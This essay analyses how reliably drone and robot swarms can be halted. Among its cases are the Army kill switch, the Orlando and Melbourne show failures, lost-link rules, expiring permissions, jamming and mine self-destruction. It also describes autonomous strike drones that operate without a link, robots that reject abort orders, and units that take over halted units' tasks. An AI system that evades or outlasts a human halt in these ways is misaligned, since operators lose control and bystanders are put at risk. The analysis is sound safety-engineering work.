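A swarm's size alone is a weak reason to think it is hard to stop. With the figures in the table, each repeat of the order makes the expected number of drones that miss it 100 times smaller, so a swarm 100 times larger needs only one more transmission to keep that number the same.

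The weak point is the assumption that repeated transmissions fail independently. If a drone is behind a tower block, three transmissions sent from the same mast a tenth of a second apart are hardly better than one. Suppose that a tenth of the 1% loss comes from obstructions that last through every repeat. Each drone then has at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of missing every transmission, however many are sent, and the chance of reaching all 100 drones never rises above about 90%. If all of the loss comes from lasting obstructions, the chance of reaching them all stays at 37%.

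A jammer or a broken transmitter can also cut off every drone at once. If that happened 1% of the time and nothing else went wrong, all 100 drones would receive a single broadcast in 99% of cases, much better than 37%. In the remaining 1%, none of them would receive it, and repeating the order would not help until the jamming stopped or someone repaired the transmitter. Shared causes therefore make it less likely that only a few drones miss the order, but more likely that all of them do.

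Losses of contact within a swarm can be far from independent, as a light show in Melbourne showed on 14 July 2023. The pilot launched 500 drones over Victoria Harbour and soon noticed that several were out of position, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report (2025). The wind at times reached double the drones' limit of 8 metres per second, according to DroneXL (2025), and the pilot put the drones in a hold. Flight Safety Foundation's *Drone Swarm Goes Awry* reports that the ground computer lost contact with about 400 of them. If each drone had lost contact independently with a probability of 1%, the chance of losing contact with even 20 would have been less than one in a million.

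The Melbourne accident is poor evidence that radio links fail first. A drone in the harbour cannot transmit, so the crashes may have caused some of the lost contact. UAS Vision's *Strong Winds Blamed for 427 Drones Falling into River* reports that the drones lost connection before they collided, but also that the ATSB found the wind triggered both the collisions and the errors. The pilot then tried to bring the drones back individually, and lost 427 of the 500. Even at five seconds per drone, recalling 500 drones one by one would take more than 40 minutes.

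Sending the stop order by a different route therefore helps more than repeating it again. A second transmitter on the other side of the tower block removes one shared cause of failure, and a second frequency removes another. The drones can also relay the order, because a drone that cannot receive the mast's signal may still receive a neighbour's.

### Relays, delays and split groups

A relayed order can reach any drone connected to the operator by a chain of working links. If the group splits into two parts with no working link between them, an order given to one part will not reach the other.

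Suppose 60 drones are searching one valley and 39 the next, with a single drone above the ridge passing messages between them. If the ridge drone leaves to recharge, an operator in the first valley can stop the 60 drones there but cannot reach the other 39. Those 39 can still communicate with each other, so they continue as a smaller swarm, and if they assign tasks by auction, they may also take over the work of the 60.

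The stop order can itself cause the split. If the ridge drone lands as soon as it receives the order, it may drop out of radio range before passing the order on. Each drone should forward the order before acting on it. After stopping, it should keep its radio on instead of switching everything off, and repeat the order to any unit that comes into range later.

Walls and floors cause the same problem for indoor robots. *Decentralized Multi-Floor Exploration by a Swarm of Miniature Robots* (Kit, Dharmawan and colleagues, 2019) describes small wheeled robots that map a building together and wall-climbing robots that relay messages between floors. Their radios can pass messages over several hops and have an expected range of about 310 metres with a clear line of sight. Earlier tests of the same communication method used up to 40 units at distances of up to 160 metres. The team did not expect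 every robot to be connected all the time inside a building, with walls in the way and batteries running low.

The robots need only short-range, intermittent contact for mapping, because each one chooses where to go from its own readings and those of whichever neighbours are in range. Kit and colleagues describe how information can also spread indirectly. If robot B acts on something it learned from robot A, robot C can benefit by observing B, without ever receiving a message from A. This works well for a map, which loses little if one robot is out of touch for a minute. It would not work for a stop order without a special rule. The robots favour unexplored places far from other robots, so if B stopped in a corridor, C would probably explore somewhere else.

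Relaying also takes time. The robots in this system broadcast their state five times a second. If a stop order had to wait for the next scheduled broadcast at each hop, it could be delayed by up to 0.2 seconds per hop, or 4 seconds over 20 hops. A drone flying at 20 metres per second covers 80 metres in that time. A single chain of relays is also unreliable. If each hop succeeds 99% of the time and failed messages aren't resent, the order gets through all 20 hops only 82% of the time.

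The shape of the group affects the delay more than its size does. With 100 drones in a line, an order that enters at one end takes 99 hops, or nearly 20 seconds, to reach the other. If the same drones fly in a ten-by-ten square and each hears only the drones directly beside, ahead of and behind it, an order from one corner reaches every drone in 18 hops, or 3.6 seconds. From near the centre it takes 10 hops, or 2 seconds. The square also has many routes to most of the drones, so one broken link rarely blocks the order.

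During those seconds, some drones have stopped and others are still moving. Suppose drones are flying in single file at 20 metres per second when the order enters at the front. Each drone flies on for 0.2 seconds after the one ahead begins to brake, so every gap shrinks by 4 metres, and drones that started less than 4 metres apart will collide unless they can swerve. If the order enters at the rear, every gap grows by 4 metres, which could put neighbouring drones out of radio range. The operator can avoid both problems by ordering all the drones to stop at a set time a few seconds ahead, if their clocks are synchronised, but the first drones to receive the order then keep moving until the last ones have had time to receive it.

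Robots can also react together without waiting for an order. In 2022, researchers proposed a method called collective conditioned reflex, modelled on how bee colonies and other animal groups avoid danger. The robots learn by trial and error, through numerical rewards. During training, a physical model determines which robots are in an emergency. Those robots receive extra rewards based on how serious the emergency is and what it could lead to, and these rewards also influence which nearby robots join the reaction. In simulations of turbulence, strong wind and a hidden obstacle, robots using this method reacted faster and changed course more safely than those using the comparison methods.

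The method could help a group of robots escape a hazard before their operator notices it, but it is not a substitute for a stop order. It responds to physical hazards around the robots, whereas an operator may want to stop a swarm that is flying normally towards the wrong target. It also limits the reaction to robots near the hazard, while a stop order has to reach every robot.

### The two generals problem

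Even if every drone hears the order, the operator does not know this until the drones reply, and replies can get lost too. Computer scientists study this through the two generals problem, also known as the coordinated attack problem. *A computer scientist looks at game theory* traces it to Jim Gray in 1978. Two generals, A and B, have troops on separate hills above a valley and want to attack a common enemy. They will attack only if they are sure they will attack together, and they can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture.

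General A sends General B a message proposing an attack at dawn. A cannot be sure that B received it, so B sends the messenger back with an acknowledgement. When it arrives, A knows that B has the plan. But B does not know whether the acknowledgement arrived, and so cannot be sure that A will attack. A can acknowledge the acknowledgement, but then A does not know whether that message arrived.

No number of messages can guarantee that the generals attack together. Suppose some exchange did. The enemy might still capture the last messenger. The general who sent that message cannot tell whether it arrived, so attacks either way. The other general must then also attack either way, or the first might attack alone. The last message is therefore unnecessary. The same reasoning removes the message before it, and so on until none are left. The generals would then have to attack without having communicated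 at all, which the problem rules out.

Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses explained the result in terms of what each general knows. In *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*, they point out that each delivered message adds at most one level of knowledge. B learns the plan, then A learns that B knows it, then B learns that A knows this. A guaranteed joint attack requires common knowledge, which is an endless series of these levels. *Common knowledge revisited* explains that messages cannot create common knowledge when delivery is not guaranteed, so any method that prevents either general from attacking alone also prevents them from attacking together, even if every messenger gets through.

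The two generals problem does not rule out reliably stopping a swarm. Each general would be worse off acting alone, but a drone that lands while the others fly on usually makes things safer. It can therefore obey the first stop order it hears without knowing whether any other drone has heard it. The operator needs only one reply from a drone to know that it received the order, and the drone can stop safely without knowing whether its reply got through.

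The problem does apply when stopping alone is dangerous. Suppose four drones are carrying a heavy load on cables. If one lands on command and the other three have not heard the order, they may drop the load or crash. No exchange of messages over an unreliable radio can guarantee that either all four stop or none do. Engineers can make a mismatch very unlikely, for instance by repeating an order to stop at a stated time, but they cannot calculate how unlikely without knowing how often messages get lost. *A computer scientist looks at game theory* notes that this probability is often difficult to establish in the situations that the two generals problem represents. The 99% in the calculations above is similarly hard to establish, because a figure measured over an open field on a clear day may be far too optimistic for a city, especially one where radio is being jammed.

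### Knowing when all activity has ended

Replies are harder to interpret when units can give each other work. Suppose an operator's computer checks 100 drones in turn to see whether they are idle. Drone 1 correctly reports that it is idle, then accepts a task from drone 80. When drone 80's turn comes, it no longer has the task, so it also correctly reports that it is idle. The computer could collect 100 correct reports of idleness even though at least one drone was always working.

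In computer science, termination detection is the task of finding out that all activity has ended. Edsger Dijkstra and Carel Scholten published one of the best-known methods in 1980. Each unit counts the messages it has sent that other units have not yet acknowledged. It acknowledges most incoming messages immediately, but it acknowledges the message that set it to work only after it has finished and its count is zero.

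1. The operator's computer gives drone A a search task. The computer's count is now 1.
2. A passes parts of the search to B and C, so A's count is 2.
3. B asks C for help. C already has work from A, so it acknowledges B's message immediately, and B's count rises to 1 and falls back to 0.
4. C finishes and acknowledges A's message. B finishes and does the same, which brings A's count down to 0.
5. A finishes its own part and acknowledges the computer's message. The computer's count is now 0, and the search is over.

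The computer never has to contact B or C, or have a record that they took part. If every message eventually arrives and no unit breaks down, the count reaches zero only when all the work has ended.

This method doesn't work if a unit goes silent. If C takes on its part of the search and is never heard from again, A's count stays at 1, so A never acknowledges the computer's message and the computer's count stays at 1 as well. The counts are the same whether C has crashed, landed safely with a broken radio, or flown on towards the next town. The method never wrongly reports that everything has ended, but the operator could wait forever. Giving up on C after 30 seconds would end the wait, but the operator would then be guessing what had happened to it.

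Robots pose two further problems that ordinary computers mostly do not. First, the method assumes that an idle unit restarts only when it receives a message, but a builder robot may restart when it senses a half-finished wall. Second, a drone with no tasks left may still be in the air. For the method to detect a halt, the units would have to ignore everything that might restart them and acknowledge the order only after reaching their safe state.

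The operator also needs a list of the units, because replies from the units that received a stop order don't show whether others missed it. Keeping the list up to date takes some effort in a swarm like that of Kit and colleagues, whose robots can join while the system is running. With an accurate list, the operator can at least tell which unit hasn't replied and send someone to look for it.

### An Army kill switch for eight drones

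The US Army Research Laboratory built a stop system separate from the drones' controls. *Design and Implementation of a Wireless Kill-Switch System* (Marshall and Everson, 2019) explains that the laboratory's procedures required a dedicated operator and a safety observer for every aircraft in the air. This was impractical for tests with many drones, and it could be hard to tell which drone was misbehaving. The laboratory wanted one person to be able to disable any drone, or all of them.

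The ground station is a box with a numbered switch for each of up to eight drones and another switch that kills them all. Each drone carries a small module with its own radio, processor and battery. When the module receives a kill command, it cuts power to the flight controller, the computer that keeps the drone stable, so the drone crashes. Because the module doesn't share power or software with the flight controller, it can disable the drone even if the flight controller has failed.

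The ground station also checks its links by sending a "heartbeat" message between six and seven times a second, to which every module replies. If a module misses 15 in a row, which takes a little over two seconds, its light on the box goes out. The operator therefore has a good idea of which drones are within reach before needing to stop any of them. However, a module that loses contact does not cut the power, so its drone keeps flying.

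In bench tests with all eight modules, the kill commands worked within a fraction of a second, even when the operator killed all eight at once. The confirmations were less reliable because when all the modules replied together, the ground station's radio might pick up only four of the eight replies, apparently at random. If each reply has an even chance of getting through in each round, the chance that all eight confirmations have arrived is about 78% after five rounds (three-quarters of a second) and 99.98% after 15. Marshall and Everson consider the delay acceptable because it affects only the lights on the box and not the drones.

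This is reasonable for eight drones, but confirming a halt would get harder as the group grew, and in a large swarm it may be harder than ordering one. A single short message can carry an order to any number of receivers, but 100 receivers send 100 replies at about the same moment. The radio could hold only 20 of its standard, longer messages at a time, and a 21st made it crash until someone switched it off and on again. The team cut each message to one byte to reduce this risk, and recommended a different radio for groups of more than eight.

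The field tests used three modules, and no drone left the ground. In one test, a drone sat seven metres from the ground station with its rotors spinning. The stop command cut power to its flight controller in a fraction of a second, but the rotors kept turning for about two and a half seconds because the motors' speed controllers had a separate power supply. A drone flying at 20 metres per second could travel up to 50 metres in that time, plus any distance it covered while falling.

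In the other test, the team drove one module to the far end of the field, 664 metres away. The heartbeat dropped out several times for up to a few seconds, until someone adjusted the ground station's antenna. The kill command worked at that distance. The manufacturer rates the radio for 28 kilometres with a clear line of sight, so the test covered less than 3% of the advertised range. Marshall and Everson expected better reception from a drone in the air but had not tested it. They advised checking the link over the full range before relying on the system.

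Cutting power is also the system's only way to stop a drone. Although the box has a "revive" switch, the flight controller restarts with its motors disarmed, so a drone that loses power in the air cannot recover. The laboratory preferred a crash to a drone flying away from the test range, which makes sense over restricted military land but not over a crowd. Marshall and Everson recommended developing a "soft kill" that would prevent the drone from flying on but still allow a controlled landing.

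### The Orlando drone show

On 21 December 2024, drones collided during the take-off of a holiday light show over Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida, and one hit a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest. He needed open-heart surgery. The drone was travelling at roughly 70 kilometres per hour, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026). Sky Elements had prepared 500 drones for the show, and the accident raised the question of whether some had missed an update.

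According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, the show's 500 drones weighed about a kilogram each, and about five of them did not accept the launch data at first. The crew worked on the Wi-Fi, and about five minutes before the show all 500 were on the network. The crew then restarted the fleet and removed the two drones that did not show green. The rest took off, but not in even layers as planned. It then emerged that the crew had never sent the file with the final flight paths, and that the centre of the show was out of position.

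The final report followed in September 2026. According to WFTV's *NTSB* (2026), investigators found that a change to the show's centre reached only 498 of the 500 drones. The other two may have been the two that the crew removed before take-off, though neither account makes this connection. If they were, they cannot have caused the collisions.

The NTSB blamed the pilot's failure to place the show's centre over the launch site and did not treat the two missed updates as the probable cause. The centre was about five metres off, so the software assigned drones to the wrong paths. A perfect radio link would still have sent the wrong centre to every drone. The show's heading was also wrong by about seven degrees, and WFTV reports that the misalignment moved the show about 18 metres closer to the spectators.

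The pilot's laptop had also not received an update before the drones were switched on. Twelve days earlier, Sky Elements had reduced the buffer around its geofence, the virtual boundary that drones are not supposed to cross, from five metres to one, but nobody changed the setting on the laptop. This left the audience with a smaller safety margin than the company's own rules required.

In Orlando, the pilot lost control of 43 drones and decided against pausing the rest, according to FOX 35 Orlando, so this is also not an example of a stop order that failed to get through. The NTSB reports that he judged it safest to let the show continue, given the steps needed to pause it and the paths the drones would have had to fly, and that the remaining drones finished the show and landed without further incident.

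In Orlando, the drones showed green although they did not have the final flight paths, so a green light evidently did not confirm that a drone had the right file. Sky Elements has since introduced signed checklists, locked flight settings, a second certified pilot and independent checks of the show's parameters. Software could also have each drone report which version of the file it holds and block the launch until all the versions match. Replies to a stop order need to be equally specific, because "order received", "landing" and "motors off" describe very different situations for anyone standing underneath.

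## What units do when they lose contact

A drone's lost-link rule determines whether it carries on after missing a stop order. The third premise, that units the order does not reach may continue, is therefore true of some swarms but not others. Armed forces have a strong reason to build swarms whose units can continue after losing contact.

The rule has to specify how long a drone must go without messages before it counts as out of contact and, in a swarm, whose messages matter. When the ridge drone in the earlier example leaves, the 39 drones in the second valley stop receiving messages from the operator but still receive them from each other. If any message restarts the timer, they can keep restarting each other's timers until their batteries run low. The timer should therefore restart only on messages that originate with the operator, and each message needs a time stamp, or the drones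 may keep restarting their timers by passing an old one around.

### What each rule needs in order to work

| Rule | When it is safe | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | The task is harmless and has a fixed end, such as photographing empty fields | Nobody can correct a mistake, and any weapon stays in use |
| Hold | The unit can wait safely and contact will probably return soon | The battery runs down, or the unit waits in a spot that no signal reaches |
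| Return | The unit knows where it is, has enough energy and has a clear way back | It navigates wrongly, meets other returning units or brings back a live weapon |
| Land | The ground below is flat and empty | It comes down on water, a road or people |
| Disarm | The weapon can reliably become inert | The vehicle is still moving, and nobody may know whether disarming worked |
| Self-destruct | Nobody is underneath | Debris falls, the charge may not go off, and a brief radio fault destroys a sound machine |

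Holding position suits a short interruption but works badly when the drone's location is blocking the signal. A drone that loses the signal behind a hill and hovers there will stay out of contact. Returning often restores contact, because the drone flies back through places where the radio worked a minute earlier. Designers can also put the rules in sequence, so that a drone holds for 20 seconds, then returns, and lands on the way if its battery runs low.

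A rule that is safe for one unit may not be safe for a hundred. If the operator's transmitter fails, 100 drones start following their lost-link rule at nearly the same moment. Suppose they all return to a landing pad that can take one drone every ten seconds. The last drone lands 16 and a half minutes after the first, so it needs enough battery to wait that long. Extra landing sites would shorten the queue, but someone has to assign them before the link fails.

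### The Fire Scout's wrong turn

On 2 August 2010, the US Navy lost contact with an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, about 75 minutes into a test flight from Patuxent River in Maryland. FlightGlobal (2010) reports that the Navy had programmed it to return to base if this happened. Instead, it flew about 20 nautical miles (37 kilometres) north-west and entered the restricted airspace around Washington.

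Some of the coverage got important details wrong. Two 2010 headlines, Engadget's *MQ-8 Fire Scout UAV resists its human oppressors, joyrides over Washington DC* and The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!*, put the helicopter over the city, but a Navy spokesman in CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* said it was about 40 miles away. Engadget also reported that it was programmed to circle, but another Navy spokesman said in AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace* that the program should have made it return to the airfield immediately and land.

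The operator regained control of the Fire Scout, an aircraft weighing up to 1.4 tonnes, by switching to a different ground station. According to CBS News, this was about 20 minutes after the loss of contact. The Navy blamed a software anomaly, restricted the aircraft's flights and developed a fix, although The Register reported that a user action also contributed.

A return rule does nothing during an ordinary flight, so the number of earlier lost links that ended in a correct return would be a more useful figure than the 1,000-plus flight hours the Navy cited for its Fire Scouts. Because links seldom fail for long, a mistake in the rule can go unnoticed for years unless testers cut the link on purpose. In a swarm, every unit would probably have the same mistake, and a jammer that cut off 100 drones at once could send all 100 the wrong way. A few correct returns by one drone are therefore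 weak evidence that a lost-link rule will work on a swarm.

### Permission that must arrive

A stop order ends a mission only if the units receive it. The alternative is for units to continue only if they receive permission, so that a radio failure ends the mission. The US Air Force adopted this arrangement for its nuclear bombers in the 1950s.

*Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*, sent to the Joint Chiefs of Staff in 1958, describes a plan called "Fail Safe". On warning of a Soviet attack, bombers would take off for their targets. At a set point on the route, each crew would turn for home unless it had received a "go" word. Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent* adds that the point varied from mission to mission, and that a crew receiving the order had to complete several cross-checks before proceeding.

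In the Air Force's tests, the "go" message reached 95% of the aircraft. Suppose that a recall message would be equally reliable, and that 100 bombers take off on a false alarm. If the crews attack unless they are recalled, about five bombers will miss the recall and fly on to their targets, which could start a nuclear war. If they turn back unless they hear "go", all 100 will turn back. The drawback of the second rule is that in a real war, about five bombers would miss the "go" message and turn back instead of attacking.

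The memorandum claims that the Air Force could launch bombers on a false alarm "without the slightest risk". This is an exaggeration, because a loaded bomber can crash and a crew can act on a mistaken order. Its comparison with missiles is more convincing. The Air Force expected its future warning radars to produce false alarms, and a missile launched in response to one "could not be turned back".

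Bombers could also hold instead of returning. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, describes bombers orbiting at "failsafe" points near Soviet territory until they received orders to attack or go home. It also reports that in a trial from September to December 1958, B-52 crews flying from Maine received frequent radio messages that required no answer, while a different message would have committed them to combat. The routine messages let the crews know that their radios were working.

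The memorandum mentions only one point at which bomber crews needed permission, whereas a drone can need it every few seconds.

### How long a permission should last

An expiring permission is authority to act that lapses unless the operator renews it. To halt the swarm, the operator stops renewing the permission, and every unit with a working timer ends its mission when the permission lapses. This includes units that a stop order would have missed, such as one behind a tower block. Because no signal has to reach the units, the last drone in a swarm of 1,000 is no harder to halt than the last of ten.

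How far a drone can travel after losing contact depends on how long its permission lasts. A drone flying at 20 metres per second with a 30-second permission can travel up to 600 metres after its last renewal before the permission lapses. It then needs more time and space to reach its safe state. A shorter permission reduces the distance but ends more missions in which the only problem is a poor radio link.

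If outages last 10 seconds on average and follow an exponential distribution, in which longer outages are increasingly rare, the chance that one lasts longer than *t* seconds is e^(−*t*/10). For 30 seconds, this is e^(−3), or about 5%. This assumes that renewals arrive almost continuously while the link works. If they arrive only every five seconds, an outage of just over 25 seconds can leave a unit without a renewal for 30 seconds, and about 8% of outages last that long.

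| Permission lasts | Furthest travel at 20 m/s | Share of outages that end the mission |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 200 m | 37% |
| 30 seconds | 600 m | 5% |
| 60 seconds | 1,200 m | 0.25% |
| 120 seconds | 2,400 m | 0.0006% |

A single outage has a 5% chance of sending a drone home unnecessarily. If a drone has ten outages during a flight, the chance that at least one of them ends its mission is about 40%. If each of 100 drones has one outage and the outages are independent, about five drones go home unnecessarily. If the whole swarm loses contact behind the same hill, either all of the drones go home or none do.

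In the table, doubling the permission from 30 seconds to 60 doubles the distance but cuts unnecessary endings twentyfold. The size of that cut depends heavily on the exponential assumption. Suppose instead that nine outages in ten average 5 seconds, while the tenth, caused by hills and buildings, averages 55. The overall average is still 10 seconds, and about 6% of outages outlast 30 seconds, which is close to the earlier figure, but 3.4% also outlast 60 seconds. Doubling the permission then saves fewer than half of the missions that a 30-second limit would have ended. A designer therefore needs to know how long the worst outages last, which the average does not show.

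Permissions for different actions can also expire after different lengths of time. A drone might need a renewal within the last five seconds to use a weapon, but only within the last minute to keep flying its route. If outage durations were exponentially distributed with an average of 10 seconds, about 61% of outages would last long enough to suspend the weapon. The drone would then be unable to strike until the link came back, but its mission would end only if the outage lasted a full minute, which would be rare.

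### The jamming objection

These calculations assume that outages are accidental. An opponent with a jammer can choose how long an outage lasts, and 31 seconds of jamming would be enough to end the mission of every drone within range. A swarm that reliably stops when it loses contact gives opponents a reliable way to stop it. Armed forces therefore want weapons that keep operating without a link, although operators cannot halt such weapons while the link is down. For an army facing heavy jamming, the risk of having its drones stopped this way is a serious objection to expiring permissions.

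TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* notes that Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, can find and attack radar transmitters whose locations were unknown at launch. TechRadar describes a drone that selects targets without a link as "essentially immune to jamming". This is fair for the command link but too strong in general, because many drones also rely on satellite navigation, which jammers can disrupt.

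In 2026, Lockheed Martin tested a defensive drone swarm called CARI at a US Army exercise. After radar detected an approaching group of drones, a truck-mounted launcher released the defenders, which arranged themselves into a three-dimensional "wall" in the attackers' path. The company reports that the wall "remained effective" after two drones temporarily lost connectivity (Lockheed Martin, 2026). It does not say how many drones formed the wall, how long the two were out of contact, or whether they lost contact with the operator or with each other. The two may have kept their positions, or the other drones may have closed the gap.

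Even at face value, this is evidence that the drones kept operating, not that they were hard to halt. Lockheed Martin does not report that the swarm's single operator tried to recall it while two drones were out of contact. The defenders lock onto individual attackers when the operator switches them to another mode, so a drone that lost contact before the switch might remain an obstacle without becoming an interceptor. That depends on a lost-link rule that the company has not described.

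The Swedish demonstration was more autonomous in that the drone chose its own target. In January 2026, at Karlskoga, a drone in BAE Systems Bofors' ALMA programme found several objects on a snow-covered range, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. TechRadar reports that people set the mission, supplied the map and pressed the start button, and that a standby pilot did not intervene. The drone had a continuous link.

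*From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), by Scaleout, the company that supplied the AI, covers what appears to be the same test but describes a drone with no network connection. It concludes that a single drone can find and pursue a target "without connectivity or operator input", and does not mention the continuous link. The two accounts are compatible if the link was only a precaution and the software did not use it to choose or pursue the target. In that case, cutting the link would probably not have stopped the attack. But nobody showed this at Karlskoga, and a drone with all the necessary software on board can still be programmed to turn back when the link fails.

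Scaleout's software does have a rule for losing sight of the target. The drone flies to where the target was last seen and keeps looking. The software stores the time of the last sighting and a confidence level for it, which Scaleout says can be used to decide whether further pursuit is justified. A designer could use the time since the operator's last message in the same way. This would involve little technical difficulty, and the reason for leaving it out would be military.

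### Swarms that fall back on local rules

In *Facultative Swarming*, Zhou and Hunt (2026) treat the loss of central control as a normal part of the design. Biologists call a behaviour facultative if an animal adopts it only under certain conditions, and Zhou and Hunt propose groups of robots that swarm in this way. A central computer plans for all the robots while communication is good. When central planning becomes impractical or impossible, the affected robots switch to local rules, then return to the central plan when conditions improve.

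The proposed reasons for switching include an overloaded computer, a subgroup beyond radio range and an operator who is tired, distracted or cut off. A subgroup that loses the link continues its task until it comes back into range. Robots near an enemy may cut their radio links to avoid detection. Robots may also reject orders from the central computer if they detect signs that someone has taken it over, and a sudden order to abandon the mission could count as such a sign. If engineers built the whole proposal without adding a separate rule for stopping, the third premise would nearly always be true of the resulting swarm.

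So far the proposal is mostly a framework. Zhou and Hunt simulated only the overloaded computer, not a broken radio link, using running times based on earlier tests of the planning software. As the load increased, their controller switched from an optimal central planner to a faster approximate one and then to local rules. It switched back when the load fell, without alternating rapidly between them. They also acknowledge a "window of vulnerability" while some robots have switched and others have not. A stop order that arrived then would reach a group following two sets of rules.

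Zhou and Hunt also argue that the central planner always directs the switch to local rules, because it is still present when the switch happens. This is true when a computer is overloaded, but not when a jammer blocks the link or a ground station loses power. A planner that has already lost contact cannot signal a robot to change mode, so someone has to choose a lost-link rule that the robot can follow on its own.

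Robots that have lost their operator could use the same local rules to keep apart, form a queue and go home instead of continuing the mission. To avoid detection, a robot can also stop transmitting and still listen, much as the B-52 crews received messages that required no answer. The operator can therefore still recall robots that keep radio silence, although the operator's transmitter may reveal its own position and a jammer can still block the signal. Facultative swarming is a proposal about how units coordinate, and it does not specify what they are still authorized to do.

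### Limits that work without a radio

One answer to the jamming objection is to let a weapon continue without contact, but only within limits it can check itself. The most commonly suggested limits are on time, area and number of engagements. This prevents a jammer from sending the weapon home early without letting the weapon continue indefinitely.

A time limit and an area limit work better together than separately. A drone that may fly for ten minutes at 20 metres per second could end up anywhere within 12 kilometres, an area of about 450 square kilometres. Confining it to a square two kilometres across reduces that area to four square kilometres. The area limit depends on navigation, because a drone that has lost satellite positioning may drift out of the square without detecting it. The drone should therefore stop when its position is seriously in doubt. People can also draw the square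 in the wrong place, as the misplaced show centre in Orlando suggests.

A limit on strikes is easy to enforce for one drone but difficult for a swarm. Suppose an operator wants no more than five strikes from 18 drones. While the drones can communicate, they can keep a shared count. If jamming also cuts their links to each other, no drone's count includes the others' latest strikes, and in the worst case all 18 attack. The operator can avoid this by giving five particular drones one strike each before launch. The limit then holds without any communication, but if one of the five crashes, no other drone can use its strike.

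These limits do not restore the ability to recall the drones. If a bus drives into the square in the third minute, or the people there surrender, the drones still have seven minutes and all their unused strikes. The limits cap the harm, but whether the cap is low enough depends on the place. Ten minutes over a town could do far more harm than ten minutes over empty sea. The conflict between resisting jamming and allowing recall remains, but only between the last contact and the first limit the weapon reaches. Commanders can shorten that interval if they give up some missions.

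### How reliably mines switch themselves off

Time limits on weapons are useful only if they work when nobody is there to check. The longest record of how reliably they work comes from mines, which armies have built for decades with self-destruct timers and batteries that run down.

The United Nations' *Amended Protocol II*, a treaty on mines, sets limits on how often anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery may fail to shut down. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a back-up that deactivates it, so that no more than 0.1% still work as mines after 120 days. If the two mechanisms fail independently and self-destruction fails 10% of the time, the back-up can fail no more than 1% of the time.

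These are design requirements, and performance in the field may be worse. In a 2002 report, GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, compared American claims about self-destructing mines with results from the 1991 Gulf War. The Pentagon's programme office for mines stated that only 0.01% of its mines failed to self-destruct, and that tests of almost 67,000 left none live. American forces reported using about 118,000 self-destructing mines in the war, so at that rate about 12 should have failed. A clearance company reported finding 1,977 failed mines in one of Kuwait's seven sectors.

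The Department of Defense objected that the company had misidentified some of what it found. The company had reported 746 failed anti-tank mines of one type, but American forces had fired only 432 of that type. Its figures are therefore too unreliable to give a precise failure rate, but they still count against the claimed rate of 0.01%. Without those 746, the company still reported 1,231 failures, about 1% of all the mines used, after searching only part of the area. About 99% of those identifications would have to be wrong to bring the number down to 12, which is what a 0.01% failure rate implies.

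According to a 1998 US Army field manual quoted by GAO, 2 to 5% of scatterable mines fail to self-destruct as intended. The proving-ground tests were large enough to support a much lower rate under test conditions, so the difference is probably due to the conditions. Army manuals warn that sand, snow, vegetation and slopes make these mines less reliable.

A mine that fails to self-destruct may still stop working, because its batteries die within 90 to 120 days, according to the programme office. In one test that GAO describes, 66 of 564 mines failed, but only one was a dud that could still explode. The other failures included mines that never armed and mines that exploded early. Humanity & Inclusion's *Landmines can no longer stop an enemy* (2025) cites American tests in which 6 to 21% of Gator mines failed, and compares this with the treaty's limit of 0.1%. That limit covers self-destruction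 and battery failure together after 120 days. The 10% limit for self-destruction alone is a fairer comparison, though part of the range still exceeds it.

A dead battery does not make the explosive harmless either. Former employees of the clearance company told GAO that what they took to be Gator mines had exploded without any apparent trigger more than a year after the war. Human Rights Watch's *Self-Destructing Mines Still Pose Significant Risks for Civilians* (2004) argues that such mines take just as long to clear as ordinary ones, because deminers cannot assume that any particular mine is safe. The United States announced two transfers of self-destructing anti-personnel mines to Ukraine as recently as late 2024, according to Mine Action Review's *Ukraine Clearing the Mines 2025* (2025).

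If drones disarmed themselves only as reliably as the Army manual's mines, two to five in a swarm of 100 would still have live weapons after their permission had lapsed. Drones could do worse, since they contain far more software than a mine, or better, since they do not have to survive being scattered over rocks and left in sand for weeks. The treaty's idea of a back-up also suits drones, because a weapon that needs battery power to stay armed will eventually become inactive even if its timer fails. A reconnaissance drone that comes home can have its timer tested before every flight, but a one-way attack drone is more like a mine, because the first full test of its self-deactivation may come after it has failed to reach its target.

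## Fault tolerance, faulty units and false stop orders

Designers build swarms to survive losses, so drones that miss a stop order may treat the drones that obeyed it as failed and take over their tasks, as drone A did in the auction example. A partial halt can therefore leave the mission nearly intact.

### Task takeover after a partial halt

Suppose 20 drones each have a different target, ranked by importance to the attacker, and a stop order reaches ten of the drones at random. The order halves the number of attacks. If the other ten drones keep their original targets, the order spares about five of the ten most important targets. If they switch to more important targets as these become free, they will attack all of the top ten, and the order will spare only the ten least important.

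*Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims* (2026) reports simulations of this kind of switching, with places in a formation instead of targets. Each drone broadcasts a claim to its place. When a drone disappears, its broadcasts stop and its claim fades. Other drones then move into the empty place if it is more important than their own. The researchers removed half of the drones without informing the rest. In 96% of runs, the survivors restored 90% of the high-priority part of the formation, in a median of 186 time steps. When three-quarters of the drones were removed, the survivors did this in 71% of runs, compared with 88% for a rival method based on auctions. With methods that did not let drones move to more important places, only about half of the high-priority places stayed filled.

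The researchers simulated failures, not stop orders, but a drone that lands and turns off its radio looks to the others like one that has failed. The effect also occurs outside formations. *Distributed Algorithm with Emergent Area Partitioning and Base Station's Situation Awareness* (2026) describes simulated patrols in which a fifth of the robots failed and the rest divided up the area again, though with only one trial for each condition. Takeover can also be fast. In an example from *Online Resynthesis of High-Level Collaborative Tasks for Robots with Changing Capabilities* (2024), one robot's camera failed and another robot took over its camera task. The calculations took about 170 milliseconds in total.

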